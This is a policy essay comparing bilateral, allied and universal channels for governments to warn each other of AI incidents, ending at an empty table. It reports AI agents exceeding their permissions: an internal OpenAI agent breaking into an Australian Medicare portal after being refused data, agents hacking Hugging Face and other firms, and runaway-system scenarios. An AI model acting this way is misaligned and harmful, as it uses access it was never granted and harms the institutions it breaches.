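# Combining bilateral, allied and universal channels for AI emergency alerts

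## What an AI alert between governments is and who might receive it

An AI alert is an urgent message from one government or body to another about an AI incident that has harmed, or may soon harm, people or systems abroad. When a government learns that an AI system operating from its territory is causing harm in other countries, it has to decide whom to warn, how soon, and how much to say. It could alert one rival over a private line, a group of allies, or every state. It could also alert all of them, by different routes and at different speeds.

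Few governments are likely to send AI alerts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China, while the risks affect every country. The paper studies jurisdictions that host no frontier developer (a company that trains models at the leading edge) and so have to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Most governments' main practical concern is therefore whether they will receive a warning.

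### Alerts, statistics and publicity

An alert is meant to prompt its recipient to act immediately, for example by closing a website or searching the logs for an intruder. Routine incident statistics can instead help regulators learn over time which systems fail and how. The AI Incident Database, a public repository, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Schwab and colleagues treat such counts as a sign of a rising pattern, not as a complete picture. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which draws on a closed session of 36 experts in London in December 2025, recommends national databases and shared international repositories for learning from incidents.

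Public disclosure is different again, because a company or government can publish a lot about AI incidents without informing the affected state. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with several incidents. It had known since August that one of its agents (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) had broken into an Australian government health portal. OpenAI had emailed an Australian agency by then, but the publication left the breach out, as Hashim (2026) observed in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*. By Hashim's account, Google discovered in July that its models had hacked other companies in May, and did not disclose it until the *Wall Street Journal* ran the story in September.

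Most incidents need no alert. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to handle one internationally. Harm may already have occurred in several countries. It may be spreading in a way that has to be stopped in another country, such as the one hosting the compromised infrastructure. Or one country may have suffered permanent damage that harms others, such as the corruption of a financial dataset on which foreign systems depend. The paper uses "alert" only for a milder notice that offers information or technical help, and calls full international mobilisation "escalation". The broader definition of "alert" given above covers both.

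### From the developer to the diplomat

Before one government can warn another, someone has to notice the incident, the government has to learn of it, and officials have to judge how serious it is. These steps delay the warning however fast the channel between states is. The developer usually notices the incident first, but not always. For example, Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action during ten of its evaluation runs.

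The Australian breach shows how long the early steps can take, although in that case the company wrote to the foreign agency itself. An internal OpenAI agent, working without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian body, it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The dates below come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, except the date of the technical briefing, which comes from Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

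| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm that the vulnerability is real | 88 |
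| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI and officials hold a technical briefing | 95 |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not found the breach in its own records. It then knew for another 29 days without telling Australia. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government because the email had gone to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. A hotline between two capitals would be worth having because it would put such a message in front of a duty officer, but it could have saved at most those nine days, about a tenth of the delay.

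The 29 days are the part that a reporting law could shorten, and several laws now set deadlines for it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists the European ones. The EU AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it, with separate deadlines for certain severe cases. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and generally a final report within a month. For the United States, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) suggests that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment.

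All of these deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware. A 24-hour rule running from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by four weeks, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days. Ortega's version would not have applied, because it covers systems that a company has released to the public and this agent was internal. Notice to an American agency would not have warned Australia unless someone in Washington had then decided to send an alert.

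That decision also takes time, because little is known at first. According to Fortune, the Australian government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until the briefing of 22 September, twelve days after the email. OpenAI had waited because it wanted to give a full account, Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), and it later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Gomez and colleagues take a similar view of how to design the rules. If the rules require confirmed harm, they may miss the theft of a dangerous model until it is too late, because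 the developer who sees the theft cannot see what the thief does next. The staged reports of NIS2 are one solution, with a short warning first and an explanation when it is available.

Australia now intends to set its own reporting deadline. In November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and it plans legislation for 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome such a requirement. However, many states lack Australia's large market and the attention it gets from these companies. Gomez and colleagues describe an "enforcement capacity gap", where the affected country lacks the authority or means to compel a developer headquartered elsewhere. A government in that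 position depends on the company's goodwill or on a message from another government.

### Three channels and two ways of joining them

A *bilateral link* is a standing channel between two governments, such as a hotline or a pair of duty desks with each other's phone numbers. The United States and China are the obvious pair, since most frontier developers are based in one or the other. A *club channel* is open only to a chosen group of states, such as a set of allies or the signatories of a declaration like the Paris Call of November 2026. A *universal duty* is an obligation to notify all states, usually through an international secretariat that forwards the message. Nuclear safety and public health both have such arrangements.

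A *layer* is one of these channels used as part of a larger design. An *outside state* belongs to neither the bilateral link nor the club, so it depends on the universal layer for any alerts. Most of the world's states would be outside states under any likely membership list.

There are two basic ways to connect all the states. One is the *hub-and-spoke design*, in which each state has a single line to a central body. When a state sends an alert, the central body forwards it to every other member, so no state has to decide which others should know.

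In the *nested design*, two states share a direct channel within a club of perhaps ten more states, and a universal channel connects the club to all the rest. An alert that starts with the pair goes first to the club and then to everyone else. At each step, somebody has to pass it on under the triggers and release rules the states have agreed. Real memberships are less tidy, because if the two states are rivals, probably only one of them belongs to the club, and that state has to pass the alert to the other members.

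The two designs can also be combined, with a hub serving as the outermost ring. They differ in who can delay a message. In a wheel, a slow or distrusted central body delays everyone equally. In nested rings, the inner states always hear first, and an outside state cannot know that an alert exists until someone passes it on.

A hub is attractive because it needs far fewer lines than direct connections between every pair of governments. If each of the United Nations' 193 members kept a direct line to every other member, they would need 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528 lines. The product is halved because each line connects two members. A hub would need only 193 lines, one for each member. A new member would add 193 lines to the direct network but only one to the hub.

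The comparison somewhat overstates the hub's advantage, because most of those 18,528 lines would never carry an AI alert. If nearly all alerts start in the United States or China, the lines that matter are the 192 that connect to the United States and another 191 that connect to China. That makes 383, about twice the 193 that a hub needs. Nested designs also need few lines. One line between two rivals, a fully connected club of ten (10 × 9 / 2 = 45 lines) and a hub for all 193 states add up to 239. The stronger argument for a hub is probably that a small government could staff one desk and watch one line, instead of relying on a busy official in a distant capital to remember to call.

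### Four tests

Any of these designs can be judged by how quickly it sends alerts, how widely it sends them, how well it protects secrets, and how willing states with relevant information would be to report it.

Speed is the time from when the sending government knows to when a recipient can act. The chain described above sets a minimum for this time, so a design deserves credit only for the hours or days it can affect.

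Reach is the share of endangered states that receive the warning. It matters most for states that do not know they are in danger. At the inquiry, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Yet Australia has far more capacity to detect intrusions than most countries. The number of recipients can also be large. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age.

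Protection of secrets matters because an alert can reveal security flaws or intelligence sources. OpenAI's email described how its model had made the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. Services Australia needed that description to repair the fault, but sending it to 193 governments before the repair, with any leaks that followed, would have helped attackers. Some alerts will also rely on intelligence. Gomez and colleagues mention a Russian-linked disinformation campaign that left no signal in any developer's systems and came to light only through intelligence services, journalists and media auditors. A government will be careful about who receives an alert that could reveal a secret source of that kind.

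Willingness to report is the hardest of the four to design for, since a channel is useless if the state that knows about an incident prefers to keep quiet. A government that reports an incident at one of its own leading firms can expect trouble for the firm and embarrassment for itself. After OpenAI came forward, for example, the Australian inquiry set out to examine whether the company could face criminal charges. Gomez and colleagues note that civil aviation makes reporting less risky by keeping accident investigation separate from blame, and the Australian review proposed looking at legal protections for those who disclose. It is less clear whether governments would give each other similar protection.

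The tests conflict. A line between two governments can be fast and discreet, but it leaves out 191 states. A duty to alert every state reaches them all, but the larger audience gives the sender a reason to say less or to wait. A combined design is supposed to let each layer supply what the others lack. It could equally serve the inner states well and leave the outside states with a late notice that contains little useful information. Views differ on whether one design can pass all four tests.

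## The case for starting with a direct line between the United States and China

Advocates of starting with a direct line between the United States and China argue that a misunderstood AI incident could do the most harm between these two countries, and that two governments can agree on a channel long before 193 can. Since September 2026 they have been able to cite an agreement, although only one sentence of it deals with incidents.

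### Why these two states

Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, so one of these two governments will often be best placed to explain a serious incident. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommend a bilateral channel partly for that reason. They also expect a channel with fewer parties to be easier to coordinate and to involve fewer rival political agendas. They have in mind emergencies such as a malfunctioning autonomous system, a stolen model spreading across the world's networks, or a hijacked AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries. In each case, American officials would need to quickly reach Chinese officials who understand the technology.

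The larger worry is that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, makes this argument from the Chinese side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. When trust is low, a false warning or an unintended cyber operation by an AI system can look deliberate. The other government may have little time to find out whether it was, and may retaliate. Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company breaks into an American electricity network without anyone in China telling it to. For the first few hours, Washington could hardly distinguish this from an attack by the Chinese state. A prompt message from Beijing that admitted the fault and offered the logs would give American officials a reason to wait. After the Medicare breach, it is easy to imagine Washington having to send a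 similar message.

The recipient would still have to believe the message. DefenseScoop (2024), covering unofficial US-China talks, reported that the other side will normally assume a military incident was intentional, and that a military can prove otherwise only if it has already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency. Many advocates therefore want regular technical exchanges as well as an emergency line.

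A two-party line is also politically easy to support, even for people who otherwise disagree widely about AI policy towards China. In *AI Dialogue with China*, the think tank R Street opposes any enforceable limit on American AI firms but counts crisis channels among the goals that would not constrain them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, holds that nothing can replace direct engagement between the two governments, even if it is modest at first.

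The weakest part of the case seems to be the claim, which advocates sometimes make, that two governments can tell each other more than either would tell 193 governments. China is the country from which Washington most wants to hide its weaknesses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software, and it set up a programme to help other organisations repair theirs. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic also turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. An alert that described an unrepaired flaw would help China's hackers as much as its defenders, so Beijing might well receive less detail than an American ally would.

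### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

The two governments had held one official meeting on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it went badly. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. The governments then went more than two years without another meeting.

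Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke afterwards of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Washington issued no parallel statement at first.

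The United States proposed the incident channel later, on 20 September, when Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. Under the proposal, each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The US trade representative said that export controls on AI chips were not part of the talks, though China has pressed for years to reopen them. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's summary of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

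The two countries reached agreement five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, with little ceremony. On the afternoon of 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still described a summit that had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced the agreement late that night in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version on 26 September, as the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

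The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. In each, the countries agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. These are "SI incidents" in the American text, after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a dialogue whose next exchange would take place "by" November. In the Chinese version, they "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue, and the next exchange is "in" November. These differences are not disagreements, but the one between SI and AI could become a disagreement if the two governments ever define what triggers use of the channel, because they would then have to settle whether an ordinary coding agent counts as super intelligence.

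Bessent described the channel more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. It would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance the wider dialogue.

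Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention the channel. In an interview the next day, Bessent said a major achievement of the trip was an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes no comment from him on the channel either. He also described Chinese models as dangerous and said that attackers were using them. The disputes over chips and export controls also remained open, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

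The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of early December, there appears to be no public sign that the channel is working.

### What the two governments have left open

The public record shows that the United States and China will have a channel for AI incidents, but not how they would use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give.

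The trigger for an alert has changed each time American officials have described the plan. In September Bessent wanted a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The agreed text provides only for a "communication channel", with no obligation to notify anyone. Bessent's November version covers serious incidents that involve a country's own models. Under that wording China would have no reason to call about an American model that had gone wrong on Chinese servers, even if Chinese engineers noticed first.

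Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident more narrowly, as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance. The Medicare breach would probably not have met this standard. A definition that keeps the line free for real emergencies will also exclude most of the incidents governments had to deal with in 2026.

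Neither text names the officials who would answer. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department on the American side, which already runs the US end of a similar message centre for nuclear risks, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier developers. For China they suggest the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The choice may be hard because, according to Asia Society, no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models, let alone for diplomacy about their risks, and China spreads the subject over at least eight ministries and other bodies without giving any of them clear authority. Xiao adds that in both countries companies and universities have most of the expertise, while governments have the power to act. Xiao would therefore begin with named emergency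 contacts in the relevant agencies, a smaller step than a hotline.

The governments have not promised a reply time. This matters because the existing military line, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, as Elmgren and Koh point out. Neither government has said whether it would tell a third state what it learned.

### A standing dialogue with an alarm attached

The most developed proposal for filling these gaps comes from the same think tank. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes building the emergency line into a permanent forum. Officials would agree on shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents, and would routinely exchange information, including about each country's domestic rules. They would also set procedures for notifying each other of an incident and meet afterward to review it.

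Only the notification procedure is strictly an alert channel, and the other functions are meant to make it usable. An American duty officer who receives a message about a "loss of control" needs to know what the Chinese sender means by the phrase, and is more likely to trust a sender who has been in touch every month. A review afterwards would let both sides correct a bad category or a slow procedure before the next emergency.

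A coordinating group would run the forum, with subgroups for military and non-military matters. Godek and Elmgren want technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives in the subgroups, which might prevent a repeat of the mismatch in Geneva. Existing defence channels would handle physical incidents involving military AI, such as a stray drone. The structure would be set up in phases.

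Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that the two governments can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some practical or strategic value in it. The agreement's history only partly supports this conclusion. It has lasted more than 25 years, an achievement between rivals, but talks under it stopped in 2022 and later resumed, according to the South China Morning Post. The forum cannot help with an incident that happens while talks are suspended.

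Elmgren and Koh propose a lighter version that would be voluntary, impose no enforceable commitments and exclude arguments over who was to blame. They would also keep it in regular use between emergencies, so that staff at each end know the procedure and each other.

An earlier proposal drew more on Cold War precedents. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, called for a line covering both civilian and military AI, or at least an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. Ruhl took the idea of a hotline from the US-Soviet agreement of 1963, and the idea of a list of reportable events from a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. An AI version of the list could include advance notice of large training runs and new military systems. Such notice goes well beyond anything in the 2026 texts, and would require each side to tell its main competitor about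 its plans.

### How earlier lines have worked

The 1963 hotline is the advocates' best precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow found that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. Ruhl quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, as saying that after a telegraph runner collected the embassy's messages, his staff could only pray that the runner would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The hotline replaced this arrangement the following year. Leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and in other crises.

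The hotline succeeded in that both governments kept it working and used it when relations were bad. It is harder to say whether it prevented a war because, as Ruhl concedes, most crisis messages are still secret, and nobody can know what would have happened without it.

The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. The two governments set up a political hotline in 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. Ruhl, Elmgren and Koh describe five crises in which one of these lines could have helped.

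| Date | Crisis | Line | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Political hotline | Beijing did not answer |
| April 2001 | A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | Political hotline | Beijing did not answer |
| October 2020 | Chinese commanders fear a surprise American attack | Defense Telephone Link | The top US general reportedly used it to reassure his counterpart |
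| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Defense Telephone Link | China left it dormant |
| February 2023 | A Chinese balloon drifts over the United States | Defense Telephone Link | China left it dormant |

Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and some successes have probably been kept secret. Still, the four failures are a serious problem for a proposal that depends on Chinese officials answering when the United States calls.

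Defenders of the line have several replies. Ruhl thinks China's silence is a reason to work harder on hotlines, because the United States and the Soviet Union also had to learn to use them, and did so through a near-disaster. Elmgren and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies, since military contacts are often the first to suffer when relations worsen. They admit that no US-China channel is immune to this, and the table shows that the political hotline went unanswered in 1999 and 2001.

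Elmgren and Koh's better reply is that the AI channel would cover only dangers both sides share, such as theft by criminals or a system that escapes control, and clearly hostile acts would be handled elsewhere. In all four failures, at least one government was blaming the other for something it had done, or was suspected of having done, on purpose. Beijing has less reason to ignore a call about a criminal gang with a stolen model. But in the first hours of a cyberattack, nobody may know whether a state, a gang or a runaway AI agent is behind it. The advocates want the line above all for incidents of this kind, which are also the most likely to happen during a dispute between the two governments.

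Unlike the failed calls, a written alert to a staffed desk delivers its information even if the leaders refuse to speak. However, the texts as they stand would not require either government to send one.

### What the line would do for everyone else

Other countries would benefit from a working line between the United States and China without ever using it. The line could help prevent a war over a misread accident, which would hurt them all, and a call that led one government to shut down a runaway system would protect anyone the system might have reached next. For many small states, these benefits could matter more than any message they might receive themselves.

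But they would not receive a warning. Had the line existed in June 2026, it would have connected Washington with Beijing while the intruder was in an Australian server. The same gap appears in one of Ruhl's own scenarios, in which an advanced AI system at a laboratory in a third country starts to behave strangely, gathering money on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. China notices and calls the United States, and the two have minutes to act together. The country that hosts the laboratory is not on the line, although its police could presumably reach the building first.

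Some advocates want to widen the arrangement eventually. Elmgren and Koh would leave the channel open to "broader participation as conditions allow", without saying who would join or when. MacCarthy and Schonander go further and imagine the bilateral talks growing into a global institution, modelled on the networks that specialised regulators in different countries use to keep in regular contact. They would keep it strictly non-regulatory and use it more to exchange testing methods and safety techniques than to send emergency messages. Neither proposal includes a rule for passing an alert to a third government.

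Without such a rule, the recipient of an alert may feel bound to keep it private. Many governments apply originator control to sensitive information, which bars recipients from passing it on without the sender's consent. If the new channel worked that way, China could learn that an American AI agent was loose in Kenyan hospitals and still need US permission to tell Kenya.

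## The case for a network of allied and willing states

Governments share more with friendly states than with rivals, so members of a club channel could send each other details that Washington would hesitate to send Beijing. They could also begin as soon as enough of them agreed.

### What allies can offer each other

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, already have most of what a club channel needs, including security-cleared staff, secure networks and common rules for handling secrets. If an American agency found an AI agent exploiting an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, it could probably send the technical description to its British and Canadian counterparts within hours, because officials settled long ago who may read such a message.

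The alliance also treats advanced AI as a common problem. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the alliance published a rare call for organisations to act on threats from frontier AI. The article appeared on 23 June, four days after OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal of one of the five members. As far as the public record shows, none of the five governments knew about the incident then, and allies can share a warning quickly only after one of them learns of the danger.

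A club can also deal with deliberate attacks, which Elmgren and Koh would exclude from the US-China line. In October, attackers made cooling units defrost at about 700 French retail sites, spoiling food and causing fires. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that France blamed Iran. An AI agent could carry out a similar attack. A government in France's position would want to warn friendly countries that use the same equipment without revealing to the attacker how much it had learned.

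A club can also include companies. OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for 29 days without telling Australia, and a club whose member developers had promised to report within a fixed time could have shortened that delay. The developer is also the most likely to be able to switch the system off.

Finally, allied and willing states can set up a network without waiting for their rivals to join. The European Union built its own alert systems for nuclear accidents and health threats this way. For AI, the closest thing to a founding document for such a network is the declaration that a group of governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026.

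### What the signatories agreed in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting, with about 50 participants in Paris and online. The newest official list of signatories is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November. It lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

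An earlier list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has only six of those states. It lacks Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups. The declaration was open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page, so those three states may have signed later.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Australia did not sign either. Governments seem to choose between such declarations case by case. France, for example, had not joined the 21 September call by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de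 l'IA*).

The Paris signatories made three commitments, on evaluating models, responsibility and early warning. In the early-warning commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and they call the deployment of rapid alert systems "essential". The wording is weaker on specific measures. The signatories "recognize the value of" strengthening existing reporting arrangements so that these classify incidents in the same way and share timely information. On a new mechanism, they recognise only the value of "exploring whether" one would help and what it might cover.

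Signatories therefore do not have to send an alert. The declaration sets no trigger or deadline for alerts and lists no contact points. A Norwegian official who learned that an AI agent was inside Canadian servers would have a good political reason to call Ottawa, but would have to decide whom to call and how soon without guidance from the declaration.

The text is better on what an alert could cover. It includes "serious cyber and AI control incidents", the latter presumably meaning cases where a system acts outside its operators' control, and also early signs of serious harm. This range is wider than the emergencies that Elmgren and Koh would put on a US-China line, and the Medicare breach would arguably qualify. The signatories also envisage alerts between companies and governments, between governments, and between companies. The last route would fit the best-known incident of the summer,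 in which an OpenAI system hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Both companies have now signed the text. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) treats the incident as the start of a run of similar disclosures.

The governments' firmest promise in this part of the text is that whistleblowers will have secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. An employee who knew that a company was withholding information about an incident could report it through such a channel, but the report would reach only one government, which would then have to share it with the others.

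Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA responded that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA had already predicted in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that states and companies would abandon, circumvent or ignore voluntary principles. The group wanted an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set common red lines for AI and check that developers respect them.

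Friendly states may warn each other without the threat of penalties. National cybersecurity teams exchange a great deal of information voluntarily, and the Paris text builds on their arrangements. But the objection is still strong when a warning would embarrass the sender, which is when an alert system most needs a rule. Shared limits would also make it clearer when to send an alert. If the signatories had agreed, for example, that no AI system may copy itself to outside servers without permission, any breach could trigger an alert. Without agreed limits, each government has to decide for itself what is serious enough to report.

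### A network that measures models

Another group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, looks at first like a natural home for AI alerts. It connects government institutes that test advanced models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it and made the United Kingdom coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

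The new name describes the work accurately. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, they discussed evaluation tools and the difficulties of testing agents. They had just finished their first joint guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which advises independent evaluators. It covers matters such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping proper logs, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. The members' next task is more guidance, especially on agents. Nothing in this published programme gives the network a role in urgent alerts. The Paris signatories apparently see no such role for it either, since they mention the network in their commitment on evaluation but not in the one on early warning.

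The network could still make alerts easier to understand. Its members' technical staff meet regularly and are developing a common way to describe what a model can do, which is much of what Godek and Elmgren hope to get from a standing US-China dialogue. The Canadian institute favours maximum transparency in what evaluators publish, with exceptions for details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. Officials drafting an alert would face nearly the same choice about what to disclose.

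Adding a duty desk would probably be cheap, but it might be politically awkward. The US institute still takes part in the network, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, described its aims there as advocating for American interests and for high-quality measurement science. Agreeing to report American companies' accidents to nine other members would be a different kind of commitment.

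### A police network that grew from eight members

The best precedent for a club channel comes from cybercrime. In December 1997 the justice and interior ministers of the G7 countries and Russia met in Washington and agreed that each country would name a contact who could be reached at any hour. Investigators needed these contacts because internet companies often delete their logs within days or weeks, while a formal request for evidence has to pass through ministries and courts.

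The Council of Europe wrote the idea into its 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Article 35 requires every party to run a contact point 24 hours a day, seven days a week, with trained and equipped staff. The drafters drew on experience from the 1997 network, which still operates alongside the convention's own.

Suppose that someone attacks a hospital in France through a rented server in Japan. The request would travel as follows:

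1. French investigators trace the attack to the Japanese server and inform the French contact point.
2. The French contact point asks its Japanese counterpart directly, at any hour, to preserve the server's data.
3. The Japanese authorities have the hosting company preserve the data. Under Article 29 they must keep it for at least 60 days, to give France time to send a formal request.
4. If the records show that the attacker came through a company in another country, Article 30 requires Japan to promptly disclose enough for France to identify that company and the route. France can then call the next country.
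5. France sends the formal request for the data itself.

The final step is slow. In 2014 the committee of the convention's parties found that replies to formal requests typically took between six and 24 months. The network works despite this because Japan only has to preserve the data urgently, and can decide later whether France may read it. An AI alert could work the same way, with an immediate request to shut down or preserve a system and a slower exchange about what it did.

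Both networks grew. The 1997 group expanded from eight countries to more than 80. The Budapest Convention came into force in July 2004 with five parties, and had 65 by the end of 2020 and about 80 by 2025, including Ghana, Sri Lanka and Brazil. The Council of Europe helped by training police and judges in countries that wanted to join, so a poor country could become a useful member of a network that rich ones had designed.

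However, some of the most important countries stayed out of the convention. Russia took part in the 1997 talks but never signed. It objected especially to Article 32, which lets investigators obtain data stored abroad without asking the other government if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data consents. China and India have not joined either, and India complained that it had no part in the drafting. Russia campaigned instead for a United Nations treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which also provides for a 24/7 network.

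### The states a club leaves out

The precedent also differs from an AI alert because a police force calls when it wants something, whereas an alert has to come from a government that already knows about the danger and may gain nothing by sharing it. The Budapest Convention, though successful, leaves such warnings voluntary. Under Article 26, a party "may" send another party useful information without being asked, and may attach conditions of secrecy.

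So it matters a great deal whether the government that knows about an incident is a member. The Paris declaration is weak in this respect because neither the United States nor China signed it. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a Norwegian power company, the other signatories would hear of it only after Norwegian engineers had noticed. Norway could then warn the other eight governments, which might protect them from the same agent, but no other signatory could have warned Norway.

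Some American companies have signed, which fills part of this gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could alert the Paris governments themselves, regardless of what the US government did. But Google and Meta have made no such commitment, and neither has any Chinese developer. A company is also a less dependable member than a state, because its government might forbid it to share information about a security matter.

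Other groups do include the United States. In November, officials from ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). None of the groups below includes China.

| Club | Member states |
|---|---|
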